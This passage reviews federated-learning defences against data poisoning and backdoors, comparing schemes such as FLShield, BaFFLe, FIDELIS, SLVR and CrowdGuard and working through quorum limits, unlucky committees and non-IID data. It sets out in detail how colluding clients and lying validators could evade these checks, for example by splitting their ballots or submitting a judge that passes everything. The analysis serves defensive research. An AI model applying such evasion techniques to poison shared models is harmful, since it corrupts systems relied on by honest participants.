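Both versions of FLShield came close to the ideal. FLTrust did little better than plain averaging, probably for the same reason that it missed the backdoors in Lavond and colleagues' tests. RFA prevented most of the mistakes the attacker intended, but its model still failed to recognise almost half the cars. Overall accuracy barely changed under any method, so a validator that reported only that figure could easily miss the attack.

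The distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 66% of the time against plain averaging, 20% against FLTrust and under 2% against FLShield. On a dataset of loan records, the version with one blend per client did worse against this attack, while the cluster version still matched the ideal.

Class-by-class reports also make validators with non-IID data more consistent. In one test on clothing images, half of each client's examples came from a single class. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they had the same main class and 0.0128 if they didn't, so the mix of classes hardly affected the reports. The test was fairly easy, since every client still had examples of other classes and all the images came from one collection.

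*FLShield* also reports that the defence failed when the server sent validators the raw updates instead of blends. Kabir and colleagues explain that a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly to other clients' data, so designs such as FedReview may have the same problem. In another experiment, validators reported the change in accuracy on each class instead of the change in loss. The server then accepted 26% of the malicious blends instead of none, and the final model recognised 25% of the cars instead of 89%. Loss also did better than the error rate in Fang and colleagues' comparison of LFR and ERR. Zhao's validators report something even coarser than accuracy.

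An attacker might try to get malicious blends into the top half by poisoning fewer examples. Kabir and colleagues tested this by varying the number of poisoned examples in each training batch of 64. With very few, the malicious blends did rank in the top half, but the backdoor was too weak to work. With four per batch, it succeeded only 3% of the time, even without a defence. This is encouraging, but the test covers one kind of backdoor, and other attacks may need less poisoning.

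FLShield assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, so it keeps half the blends and therefore discards honest updates in every round. In the label-swapping test, the version with one blend per client removed every malicious update and about 13% of the honest ones. Kabir and colleagues note that FLShield sometimes beat the ideal defence, because it also filters out honest updates that generalise poorly. Those updates may well come from the clients with unusual data, and losing them in every round would do the same kind of harm as Krum.

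### Votes on the global model

BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, has clients test the global model rather than the individual updates. Once a model has matured, its errors change slowly from one round to the next, so the test looks for sudden changes. For example, a backdoor that makes the model classify cars with striped backgrounds as birds will often cause other mistakes with cars or birds.

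1. The server sends ten random validators the new model and the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted, where ℓ is the length of the look-back window.
2. For every model and every class, a validator measures two error rates on its own data. One is the share of examples that belong to the class and get a wrong answer, and the other is the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
3. It computes how these rates change between consecutive models. With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives a list of 20 changes.
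4. It checks whether the newest list is an outlier among the earlier ones. The measure it uses, the local outlier factor, is high when a point lies further from its nearest neighbours than they lie from theirs.
5. If the factor is above the average for recently accepted models, the validator votes to reject. The server discards the new model if the number of such votes reaches the quorum, and otherwise accepts it.

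Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on a dataset of handwritten characters with 3,550 clients. The data were non-IID, and ten clients contributed in each round. A single malicious client occasionally tried to replace the whole model with a backdoored one, and no validator had any pictures with the backdoor's feature. In the handwriting experiment, the attacker relabelled a whole class. They also had the server run the same test alone, using 10% of the CIFAR-10 data and 1% of the handwriting data. The table gives percentages with a quorum of five.

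| Data | Window ℓ | Votes: false rejections | Votes: missed attacks | Server: false rejections | Server: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.7 | 10 | 19.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 2.1 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Handwriting | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Handwriting | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwriting | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Andreina and colleagues repeated this with the server holding 5% and 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, and in a third arrangement they added the server's vote to the clients'. With windows of 10 and 20, the false rejection rate was 0.7% to 4.3% whenever clients voted, and 11% to 19% when the server decided alone.

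The drop in false alarms may come mostly from voting rather than from the variety of the clients' data. If each of ten validators wrongly flags 15% of clean models, about as many as the server did, and their mistakes are independent, five or more will agree on a false alarm in only 1% of rounds. The quantity of data doesn't explain the difference, since a server with 10% of CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images and ten clients have about 4,500 between them. A server could perhaps get some of the same benefit by splitting its own data into ten parts, validating the model on each part separately, and taking a vote.

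Detection depends heavily on the window length. With a window of 10, the defense missed every attack on the handwriting data, and with a window of 30, it missed more than half the attacks on CIFAR-10 in the setting shown. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, but a provider with a different task would have no attacks on which to tune the length. On the handwriting data, any quorum from three to nine worked perfectly because every validator detected the attack. On CIFAR-10, quorums between five and seven worked best.

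The detection rates also come from very few attacks. Andreina and colleagues describe five runs with three poisoned updates each, but the reported rates fit two per run better. The miss rates are all multiples of 10%, and the false-rejection rates for the shorter windows are multiples of 1/140, as five runs with 28 clean rounds each would give. So a miss rate of zero probably means zero out of ten. A defence that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

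The adaptive attacker in *BaFFLe* knows the test, the window and the quorum. It trains its backdoored model until the model passes the test on the attacker's own data. Judging from the miss rates, each of the three divisions of CIFAR-10 seems to have had nine such attacks. If so, the clients' votes missed one of the 27 attacks, the server alone missed six, and the two together missed none. This supports the argument that an attacker can't prepare for data it has never seen, although six misses against one is a small difference to base it on.

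Andreina and colleagues did not include lying validators in their BaFFLe experiments and only calculated how many a given quorum could withstand, whereas Kabir and colleagues simulated validators that falsify their reports. The votes in BaFFLe were also sometimes close, with up to half the honest validators failing to notice an adaptive attack.

In all the attacks, one client tried to replace the model in a single round. A patient attacker might instead change the error rates only slightly each round. Each poisoned model that the server accepted would then join the history that validators use to judge the next one. Kabir and colleagues say that neither BaFFLe nor Zhao's method can detect targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact. This is somewhat unfair, because both methods look at classes separately, and BaFFLe detected a backdoor that affected only some cars. But the poor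 results for accuracy in FLShield's own tests suggest that checking error rates on small private datasets will miss subtler changes.

### What validators and the server can see

BaFFLe reveals the least to validators, because it sends them only global models, which clients receive anyway for training. But it still shows them more than ordinary training would, since a phone that takes part in one round out of a thousand would normally never see two consecutive models. A validator with 21 consecutive models can subtract each from the next to get the combined update of each round.

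Zhao's validators see the average of about five updates. Averaging fewer updates makes a poisoned one easier to spot but reveals more about each client. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the size of updates and add random noise to each sub-model before sending it out. Accuracy didn't drop significantly while the noise variance stayed below 0.003.

FLShield relies on the blending itself to protect clients' privacy. Kabir and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct clients' pictures with a leading inversion attack, giving the attacker the correct labels. On a measure of how different two pictures look, where zero means identical, the best reconstruction scored 0.09 from a single client's update and 0.45 from a cluster's blend. The pictures reconstructed from the blends were unrecognisable.

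An unusual client could still end up in a cluster by itself, because the clustering sets no minimum size, and its "blend" would then be its own update. The other version produces as many blends as updates, so colluding validators that received all the blends might be able to recover the original updates. The inversion tests don't cover this case. Blending also adds little privacy for the keyboard model described earlier, since a non-zero entry still shows that somebody in the blend typed the word.

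The methods differ just as much in what the server sees. BaFFLe works with ordinary secure aggregation, which was one of the main goals of its design. Zhao and colleagues write that secure aggregation prevents a server from detecting anomalies in updates. But their own method doesn't seem to require the server to inspect individual updates, because it forms the groups at random and gives every update in a group the same weight. The server could run secure aggregation separately within each group, which would hide each client's update among five instead of fifty.

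FLShield can't use this shortcut because the server must compare the updates to blend them and needs the originals again at the end. Kabir and colleagues offer a variant in which each client splits its update into two parts that add up to the whole and sends one to each of two servers. The servers compute the blends together without either seeing a full update. As with FLTrust's encrypted variant, this presumably fails if the servers collude. *SLVR* also uses cryptography, to run checks on several clients' private data while keeping the guarantee of secure aggregation.

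### What a rejection costs honest clients

Kabir and colleagues object to global tests because each rejection also discards the honest updates, so an attacker that poisons every round can halt training. The objection is sound, but its importance depends on how common attackers are.

Suppose malicious clients attack whenever the server picks them, and validators catch every attack and never raise a false alarm. With ten contributors, BaFFLe keeps an honest update only if the other nine contributors are honest too. With groups of five, Zhao's design keeps one only if the other four clients in the group are honest, assuming the server removes whole groups. FLShield with one blend per client keeps half of all updates, all of them honest under these assumptions. The table shows the share of honest updates that each design keeps.

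| Malicious clients | Random groups of five | FLShield | BaFFLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 51% | 91% |
| 10% | 66% | 56% | 39% |
| 40% | 13% | 83% | 1% |

When attackers are rare, FLShield wastes the most updates, because it discards half of them whether or not anyone attacks. With 40% malicious clients, BaFFLe would waste more, because it would hardly ever accept a model. BaFFLe's experiments used one attacker and a few attacks per run, which is well within the range where it does well, whereas FLShield's main tests all had 40% malicious clients. The two sets of results are therefore weak evidence of which defence is better in the same system.

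BaFFLe also can't identify the attacker, so an attacker can try again the next time the server picks it. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) addresses this by giving each client a reputation. A sample of clients reports the loss of the latest global model, and the server averages the reports. If the average loss is too far above the last approved model's, the server restores the approved version and sharply lowers the reputation of every client that contributed to the rejected one. Otherwise, it approves the new model and raises its contributors' reputations. The server uses these reputations as weights when it draws clients for later rounds.

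Honest clients also lose reputation whenever they share a round with an attacker. With ten clients per round and 1% of them malicious, an honest client would lose reputation in about 9% of its rounds and an attacker in all of them, so their reputations would soon diverge. With 40% malicious, the honest client would lose reputation in 99% of its rounds, and reputation would hardly distinguish it from an attacker. Averaging the reports also removes the protection of a vote, since a single client can get a clean model rejected by reporting an enormous loss.

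## How colluding clients defeat cross-checking

When clients validate one another's updates, a malicious client can influence training through its validation reports as well as its own updates. Colluding clients can make their poisoned updates similar to one another, so that a server looking for outliers classifies them as normal. They can also use their reports to approve each other's poisoned updates or reject clean updates from honest clients.

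If only the server validates updates, colluding clients can't vouch for or condemn them, because the server collects no verdicts from clients. They can still make their own updates resemble one another. This doesn't help against Zeno, which tests each gradient by itself, but near-copies probably get past LFR combined with Krum.

In FLShield, resemblance among malicious updates can even hurt the attacker, because it puts them into the same blends. In one round of a label-swapping test, Kabir and colleagues found that every blend made mostly of malicious updates ranked in the bottom half. An attacker would do better to imitate honest updates or to corrupt the validators' reports.

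### How many lying validators a vote can withstand

The simplest case is BaFFLe, where validators vote on each new global model and reject it if at least q of them vote against it. Suppose m of the n validators are malicious and h = n − m are honest. A share a of the honest validators wrongly flags a clean model, and a share b misses a poisoned one.

1. When the model is clean, all m malicious validators can vote against it, and a·h honest ones join them by mistake. To keep the model, the server needs m + a·h < q.
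2. When the model is poisoned, the malicious validators vote for it, and only (1 − b)·h honest ones vote against it. To reject the model, the server needs q ≤ (1 − b)·h.

A quorum therefore works only if

m + a·h < q ≤ (1 − b)·h.

A value of q that satisfies this exists only if m < (1 − a − b)·h. With perfect validators, this is the usual honest majority, m < h. If a + b = 0.5, there must be fewer than half as many malicious validators as honest ones, so less than a third of the committee can be malicious.

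In BaFFLe's experiments, up to half the validators missed an adaptive attack. The table applies that worst case (b = 0.5) to ten validators who never raise a false alarm (a = 0).

| Malicious | Honest | Votes against a clean model | Votes against a poisoned model | Quorums that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | none |

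With three malicious validators, the quorum would have to be a whole number greater than 3 and at most 3.5, which is impossible. Andreina and colleagues give a slightly looser estimate, that m must be below 3.33. Their estimate comes from the same inequality but ignores that votes are whole numbers, so it appears to allow three malicious validators.

The experiments used a default quorum of five, which is too high for the worst case, where only half of the honest validators notice the attack. If even one of the ten validators is malicious, half of the remaining nine can't reach five votes. Five is a good choice when every honest validator notices the attack, as on the handwriting data, because it then withstands four malicious validators out of ten.

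The BaFFLe paper uses the symbol ρ in two senses, which can lead readers to set the wrong quorum. In the quorum formula, q = ρ·(n − m), ρ has to be the share of honest validators who judge correctly. In the estimate of 3.33, it is the share who judge wrongly. The two shares are equal when ρ is 0.5, but not when it is 0.4, for which Andreina and colleagues give a limit of 3.75 malicious validators. If three validators are malicious, putting 0.4 into the quorum formula gives 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and those three could reject every clean model by themselves. The correct share is 0.6, which gives 4.2 and so a quorum of four.

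The estimate also assumes that honest validators never flag a clean model. The paper's stricter derivation of the quorum lets the mistaken validators err in both directions. If half of them did so, no quorum would work even without malicious validators. The true false-alarm rate is probably much lower. At 15%, roughly the server's rate when it tested alone, only a quorum of four would still work with two malicious validators.

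Validators who don't answer weaken cross-checking further. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server could accept a model by default unless q validators reject it, so a missing vote has the same effect as a vote to accept. Honest phones that lose their connection then add to b, and a malicious validator can support a model by not voting.

### Unlucky committees

The quorum condition limits the number of malicious validators in a single round. Andreina and colleagues assume an honest majority among the clients chosen for each round, but random selection doesn't guarantee one, even if most clients overall are honest.

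Suppose that a fifth of a large population of clients is malicious, the server draws ten validators at random each round, and it takes a quorum of five votes to reject a model. In about 33 of every 1,000 rounds, at least five of the validators are malicious and can reject any model. In about 6 of those 33 rounds, at least six are malicious, and they can also let a poisoned model pass, because the four or fewer honest validators can't reach the quorum even if all of them notice the poisoning.

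The 33 rejections delay training by only about 3%. The six chances are more serious, because a single round can replace the whole model. Timing matters too. When Andreina and colleagues planted backdoors early in training on CIFAR-10, the backdoors disappeared from the immature model within about a round.

If the server draws the validators after the updates arrive, the attacker can't easily tell which rounds are favourable. In BaFFLe as Andreina and colleagues implemented it, the clients chosen to train in one round first vote on the model from the previous round. A malicious client therefore has to send its update without knowing how many accomplices will vote on the result, though it can try again if the attempt fails.

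Changing the quorum reduces one risk and increases the other. The table again assumes ten validators, a population that is 20% malicious, and no false alarms from honest validators.

| Quorum | Liars can force a rejection | Poisoned model passes, if every honest validator notices | Poisoned model passes, if each honest validator has a 50% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | under 0.01% | 17% |
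| 4 | 12% | 0.09% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 12% | 95% |

The last column is high partly because honest validators make mistakes. With a quorum of five and no lying validators, 38% of these subtle attacks would pass. Lying validators raise that to 63%.

A larger committee reduces both forced rejections and missed attacks only if the quorum is between 20% and 40% of its members. Doubling the committee from ten to 20 validators while keeping the quorum at half cuts the chance of a forced rejection from 3.3% to about 0.3%, but raises the chance that a subtle attack passes from 63% to 76%. On average, only 40% of the committee votes against a subtly poisoned model (half of the 80% who are honest), and a larger committee makes it more certain that the votes fall short of 50%. With 100 validators and a quorum of 30, both risks are between 1% and 2%,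 but communication is ten times that of a ten-validator committee.

Splitting the validators into small panels makes it more likely that malicious clients will form a majority on some panels by chance. In Zhao and colleagues' design, a group is removed if two of its three validators report negatively. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, at least two of the three validators will be malicious about 10% of the time. With ten groups, malicious validators could therefore remove about one group per round, whatever the honest validators report.

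### Lying validators in FLShield

Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against a single attacker who controls both contributors and validators. The contributors send poisoned updates, and the validators try to get them accepted. The attacker knows how FLShield works and can estimate what the honest validators will report. Its false reports have to lift the malicious blends into the top half of the ranking while staying close enough to honest reports to pass the server's outlier filter.

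The researchers designed two attacks. The "adaptive" attack adjusts the false reports over 1,000 optimisation steps, trying to raise the scores of malicious blends and lower those of honest ones while staying close to the average honest report. The "advanced" attack starts from truthful reports and changes them as little as possible to raise a malicious blend's score on the class where it does worst and lower the honest blends' scores on that class.

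Neither attack achieved much on CIFAR-10. Kabir and colleagues tested each one with label swapping and with a distributed backdoor, against both versions of FLShield. The server removed every malicious update in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, which used the advanced attack with the backdoor against the version that clusters updates, the server removed 90% of the malicious updates and wrongly discarded 10% of the honest ones, whereas it had made no mistakes when all reports were truthful. The backdoor still succeeded only 2.5% of the time, up from 1.7%.

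The adaptive attack may be weaker than it could be. Its published formula squares the scores, so a very bad score for a malicious blend counts as much as a very good one. If the score starts negative, as it may well on the class under attack, the optimisation would push it lower. The advanced attack doesn't have this problem and is the better test.

The outlier filter is essential to these results. When Kabir and colleagues turned it off during the advanced attack with label swapping, the defence failed. The figures are percentages.

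| | Malicious updates removed | Honest updates kept | Cars recognised by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 100 | 87 | 83 |
| Without the filter | 10 | 27 | 16 |

These figures fit rounds in which the server receives 10 malicious and 15 honest updates and accepts 13. All 13 are honest with the filter, but nine are malicious without it. In the earlier comparison, a model trained with plain averaging recognised 51% of the cars under the same label swapping, so letting clients report without a filter did far more harm than having no defence.

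The filter fits an ellipse around the bulk of the reports and discards those far outside it. Two other outlier detectors gave identical results on IID data and on two kinds of non-IID data. All such methods treat the majority as normal, so if most of the validators lied together, the filter would discard the honest reports. It therefore also depends on FLShield's assumption that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Kabir and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 45% in a label-swapping test on clothing images and saw no noticeable drop in performance, but that experiment tested poisoned updates rather than false reports.

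If 40 of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew a committee of 25 validators at random, malicious clients would have a majority in roughly one round in eight. It's hard to see how the server could then remove every malicious update throughout training. The experiments may have fixed the share of malicious clients in each round, which would make them a good test of the filter but not of random selection.

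Kabir and colleagues also consider an attacker who creates fake clients, uses each for one attack, and then replaces it with a new one. Giving each client a reputation, as in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, would not help the server against such clients. FLShield avoids this problem because it judges every report without relying on earlier ones.

### How non-IID data hides false reports

False reports are easiest to spot when honest reports agree. Non-IID data makes honest validators disagree, so false reports from dishonest validators can pass as ordinary disagreement. The "A Little Is Enough" attack similarly hides poisoned updates within the normal variation among honest updates.

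Suppose ten validators score two blends by how much each lowers the loss. The true averages are 0.03 for an honest blend and 0.02 for a poisoned one. Four of the validators are lying, and a filter accepts any report within two standard deviations of the honest average. The liars can pass the filter by raising the poisoned blend's score by two standard deviations and lowering the honest blend's by the same amount, which shifts the gap between the averages by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations. If honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.002, the gap shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.007 and the honest blend still wins. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the poisoned blend wins by about 0.02.

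Voting has a similar problem, because a validator with few examples of the affected class will often miss an attack. These misses increase b and reduce the number of liars the vote can tolerate. Andreina and colleagues argue that no defence based on clients' opinions can rely on a simple majority when data is unevenly distributed, because honest mistakes would give malicious clients a considerable advantage.

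FLShield's class-by-class scores reduce disagreement among honest validators, which makes false reports easier to spot but also makes honest reports easy to predict. A malicious validator can run the test correctly on its own data, use the result to estimate what honest validators will report, and work out how far it can deviate without being noticed.

Rare classes are probably the weakest point, because FLShield's server has to estimate many of the scores for them from a few reports. Suppose three of ten validators are malicious and only two of the seven honest ones have enough examples of a rare disease. If the three malicious validators claim to have examples too, they supply three of the five reports on that disease. Kabir and colleagues found that even simple averages filled in missing results well, but they tested this by deleting results at random, which doesn't leave one class to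 a handful of validators.

Zhao and colleagues' design may be easier for colluding clients to exploit, because clients report which classes they can test. The colluders could all claim to hold the rarest class and take over most of the tests for it.

### When every client votes

A system can avoid unlucky committees by letting every client vote. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) does this without a central server. The clients all test on the same public dataset instead of private data, and they record their votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single client can alter.

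1. Each client trains a "judge", an anomaly detector that learns what gradients look like during clean training. Its input is 45 summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the gradients' size.
2. Each client tests every judge on a clean part of the public dataset and passes those that call it normal. The clients encrypt these votes and decrypt only the totals. The judge with the most passes serves for the rest of training.
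3. In each round, every client runs every update through the chosen judge and publishes a signed vote.
4. The clients average the updates that more than half the votes accept.

All honest clients run the same test on the same data, so they should all reach the same verdict. If the test is right, any honest majority is enough for a correct vote, and the stricter limits that apply to BaFFLe don't matter. Voting protects against clients that lie about their verdicts, but it can't correct an error in the test, because every honest client makes the same error.

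The judge seems to flag honest updates often. Carney and colleagues trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs, and a quarter of the clients relabelled some of their dogs as cats. After the first few passes over the data, the judge caught 95% to 100% of the poisoned updates, but its F1 score, which also counts honest updates flagged by mistake, was mostly 70% to 75%. Together these figures imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the honest updates. The final model was more than 98% accurate with up to 35% of clients malicious, but it started from a network already trained on other images, and the task is easy.

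The choice of the judge is a more serious weakness. The clients test the candidates only on clean data, so a judge that calls everything normal gets a perfect result. Suppose one client in 100 is malicious, submits such a judge, and votes against all the others. Its judge gets 100 passes, while honest judges can get at most 99. As Carney and colleagues describe the procedure, a single client could therefore decide which judge everyone uses, and the honest majority would then accept every poisoned update. Testing the candidates on known poisoned updates as well would make this attack harder.

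Carney and colleagues list poisoning the judge as one of the attacker's goals, but assume that malicious clients follow the protocol. In their experiments, malicious clients only swapped labels and never submitted a dishonest judge or voted falsely.

The shared dataset makes false votes easier to detect, because anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with a client's signed vote. With private data, nobody else can check a report this way. But the shared dataset also lets attackers test their updates in advance, as EIFFeL's public check does.

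Having every client test every update takes a lot of work, and Carney and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of clients could do the testing in future. That would bring back the risk that a committee contains too many colluding clients by chance.

### Attacks with and without coordination

Research on poisoning usually assumes that malicious clients can coordinate. *XFED* (2026) questions whether this is realistic in a large system. Attackers typically need to control about 20% of the clients, which is 200,000 phones in a system of a million. To coordinate them, the attacker would need a command server that could reach them all. Firewalls might detect the traffic, and losing the server could end the attack.

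The paper proposes an attack that requires no communication between clients. The attacker spreads malware, and each infected device then poisons its own updates using only its own data and the global models it receives. With 20% of clients infected, the attack lowered a digit classifier's accuracy by about 80 percentage points under four defences that compare updates. The loss was 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and 7 points under FLTrust. Coordination still helped in some cases. Under the trimmed mean, an older attack that is tailored to the defence and shares information between clients lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 15 for the new one.

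*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) assumes that malicious clients send their updates to an outside coordinator, which knows the server's defence and adjusts the updates together before the clients submit them. One of the defences tested tracks each client's updates over time. With only 10% of clients malicious, accuracy under that defence fell from 91% to 67% on digits and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10.

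The coordinator also prefers updates that cause the server to flag honest clients. If the server judges each client by comparison with the others, colluding clients can therefore get honest ones flagged even when nobody votes. Testing each update by itself on clean data would not have this weakness, but Shaaban and colleagues did not attack a defence of that kind.

The difficulty of coordinating clients depends on the size of the system. Shaaban and colleagues simulated 40 to 300 clients, so 10% is at most 30 devices, which is far easier to manage than 200,000. *XFED* argues that attackers would also struggle to coordinate in a small consortium because they would have to break into several well-protected organisations, but this doesn't apply to members who choose to cheat together.

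Neither study tested its attack on a system in which clients validate one another. Malicious validators need very little coordination, at least when they only vote yes or no. Without communicating with anyone, a validator can support every accomplice by always voting to accept, or oppose every honest contributor by always voting to reject. Malware could therefore do this as easily as it poisons updates, and the limits on m derived above apply either way.

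Coordination helps when the attacker wants validators to accept poisoned models and reject clean ones. A validator acting alone could run the test and report the opposite result, but if the test missed a backdoor, the validator would vote against its accomplice's model. Coordination also helps when the server filters validators' reports, as in FLShield, because validators can agree on how much to falsify the scores without standing out.

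## Making validators' reports harder to fake

A malicious validator can lie by running the test and reporting a different result, or by running the test correctly on data it has tampered with. Cryptography and secure hardware can prevent the first kind of lie but not the second, because proving that a computation was done correctly doesn't prove that the data hadn't been tampered with.

Suppose a validator has ten pictures of horses and relabels them as deer. A poisoned model that calls nine of the horses deer then scores 90%, while an honest model that recognises all ten as horses scores zero. A proof that the validator computed these scores correctly would still be valid. Other clients could find the false labels only by looking at the pictures, which are private.

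### Scoring updates on secret-shared data

In SLVR, a group of computing nodes scores the clients' updates instead of the validators. Clients give the nodes their updates and a small random sample of their training data, and the nodes calculate the scores without seeing either. They use secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together although each has only meaningless fragments of the inputs. For example, a client could split the number 42 into 17, 60 and 65, which add up to 42 modulo 100. With three nodes, each holds two of the three fragments, so one node alone learns nothing but any two can recover the number.

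Let m be the number of clients and c the number assumed to be malicious. A round works as follows.

1. Each client splits its update and its validation sample into fragments and sends them to the nodes.
2. For each client, the nodes draw a random "check committee" of 2c + 1 clients.
3. For each committee member, the nodes compute the accuracy of the client's new model on that member's sample and subtract the accuracy of the current global model.
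4. They discard the c/2 highest and c/2 lowest of these differences and average the rest to get the client's score.
5. They keep the m − c updates with the highest scores, except any whose length exceeds a set multiple of the median length.
6. They combine the remaining updates and reveal only the result to the server.

A validator can no longer make up a score or see anyone else's update. It also can't treat each update differently, because the nodes use the same sample for every update it helps to judge. But it can still submit a sample with wrong labels, such as images of horses labelled as something else.

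In return, clients have to trust that fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt. If two of three nodes colluded, they could recover the clients' updates. They could also recover the private validation examples, which clients never send out in ordinary federated learning. *SLVR* assumes that malicious clients may collude with corrupt nodes. With suitable cryptography, the design also protects against nodes that break the protocol, although such a node can still stop the computation.

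A committee of 2c + 1 always has an honest majority, but the trimming doesn't make full use of it. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, a committee has 21 members, and the nodes discard the five differences at each end. That is nearly always enough, because only about two members are malicious on average. With 20 malicious clients, a committee has 41 members and the nodes discard the ten differences at each end, but roughly one committee in ten has more than ten malicious members. Some of their false scores then count, so the median would be safer.

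### How well SLVR withstands attacks

The experiments model the worst case of false validation data by letting the attacker set its validators' scores directly, giving the maximum of +1 to every accomplice's update and the minimum of −1 to every honest client's update. The table shows accuracy in percent after 500 rounds of an adaptive attack by 10 of 100 clients.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
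|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit based on clients' updates | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Length limit based on public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Limited distance from a reference update | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

*SLVR* puts the gain on CIFAR-10 at up to 50%, but in the table SLVR leads the best rival by 44 percentage points and the worst by 61. Under three simpler attacks, all the methods were within three points of one another on CIFAR-10.

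The methods SLVR was compared with check only the size or direction of an update, so the results show that testing accuracy on real data helps. They don't show whether SLVR is better than other methods that use clients' data, such as FLShield.

The adaptive attack could also have been stronger. The attacker picks the most harmful update whose accuracy on the attacker's own data would still rank in the top half of the honest models. This limit is sensible for an attacker without accomplices among the validators, but an attacker with lying validators could risk a more harmful update and rely on their false scores whenever enough of those scores remain after trimming.

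A second version of SLVR scores a model by how confident its predictions are. It did about as well in these tests, but its score ignores the labels, so a poisoned model that gives wrong answers with high confidence could rank well.

### When clients' data change

To test whether SLVR adapts when clients' data change, the researchers started with 100 clients holding handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Every 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 clients switched to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, or 20 new clients joined with such photographs. The earlier methods lost about 30% of their accuracy or stopped improving, while SLVR kept adapting. The methods that limit the length of updates rejected every update from the SVHN clients, because these were much longer than those from the MNIST clients.

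Part of that loss comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. They tested the models on MNIST alone before the change and on both datasets afterwards, so a model that stayed just as accurate on MNIST would still appear to get worse.

This experiment also ran without SLVR's own length limit. That limit is a multiple of the median length, like the one used by a rival method that rejected the SVHN updates, so SLVR would probably have rejected them too with the limit on. The results therefore don't show that one configuration can both resist attacks and adapt to new data.

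SLVR also drops only a fixed share of updates. If it is configured for 10 malicious clients out of 100, it keeps at least half of the 20 SVHN updates even if all 20 rank last. Some of its advantage may come from this rule rather than from the fresh validation data.

The computation is slow. On a laptop simulating three nodes, testing 20 clients' copies of an image model with 11 million parameters took about 7 minutes over a fast local network and 58 minutes over a slower long-distance connection. At that slower speed, 500 rounds would take 20 days. Each validator supplied only ten examples, and the nodes used a less computationally demanding form of cryptography that assumes they follow the protocol. The test required 100 pairings of an update with a validator, but the attack experiments, which had 100 clients, would require 2,100.

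### Running the test in trusted hardware

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022; presented at the NDSS conference in 2024) leaves the test with the clients but runs it in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Another machine can check that the enclave is genuine and runs the right program before sending it anything. CrowdGuard is designed mainly for cross-silo systems, where the clients are organisations such as hospitals that are likely to have suitable computers.

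The server also uses an enclave, which collects the clients' models and sends all of them to every client's enclave. Each client's enclave tests the models on the client's data and votes on each one. The server then removes the models that fail and averages the rest.

Like TAG, the test looks for a backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs, but it examines every layer of the network instead of only the final scores. It measures how far each model's outputs moved from those of the old global model and divides this by how far the outputs of the validator's own model moved. It then subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign. If the validator's own model moved by 0.20, a model that moved by 0.22 gets 0.01 and one that moved by 0.30 gets 0.25, so unusual models stand out. The enclave condenses these values into one number per model. If the numbers above the median are distributed differently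 from those below it, the enclave divides the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller one, and repeats the test on the rest.

Under a simple majority vote, if 49 of 100 validators lie to protect a poisoned model, one mistake by an honest validator is enough to save it. CrowdGuard's server therefore treats each validator's votes on all the models as one ballot. It sorts the ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster, and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one.

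This should remove liars who vote alike, but colluding validators could split up. Suppose 20 of the 49 colluders vote the wrong way on every model and form the cluster that the server discards. The other 29 vote correctly on everything except one poisoned model, which they approve. If each honest validator has a 1% chance of error on each of the 100 models, only about 19 of the 51 will submit a perfect ballot, and the 29 identical false ballots will win. Rieger and colleagues found that honest validators rarely made mistakes, so this weakness probably couldn't have shown up in their experiments.

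In those experiments, CrowdGuard classified every model correctly on CIFAR-10 with 9 of 20 clients malicious and with 49 of 100. It did so with several kinds of backdoor and non-IID data, including a test in which no two clients shared a class. The attackers knew the defence and tried to keep their models close to the old global model or to imitate the layer outputs of an honest one. CrowdGuard failed only in the first round of training from a random starting model, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor had no effect that early. In a separate test, BaFFLe let through a backdoor that worked 80% of the time, while CrowdGuard blocked it.

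The enclave prevents a client from altering the test or copying other clients' models to reconstruct their training data. But the client still supplies the validation data, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves protect the models' confidentiality, not the integrity of the votes. Clients must also trust the hardware, though researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as traces a computation leaves outside the enclave. CrowdGuard's threat model excludes these attacks.

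Each client took 29.5 seconds to test 20 models inside an enclave and 12.8 seconds outside it using a graphics processor. Sending every model to every client takes about 400 transfers per round with 20 clients and about 10,000 with 100.

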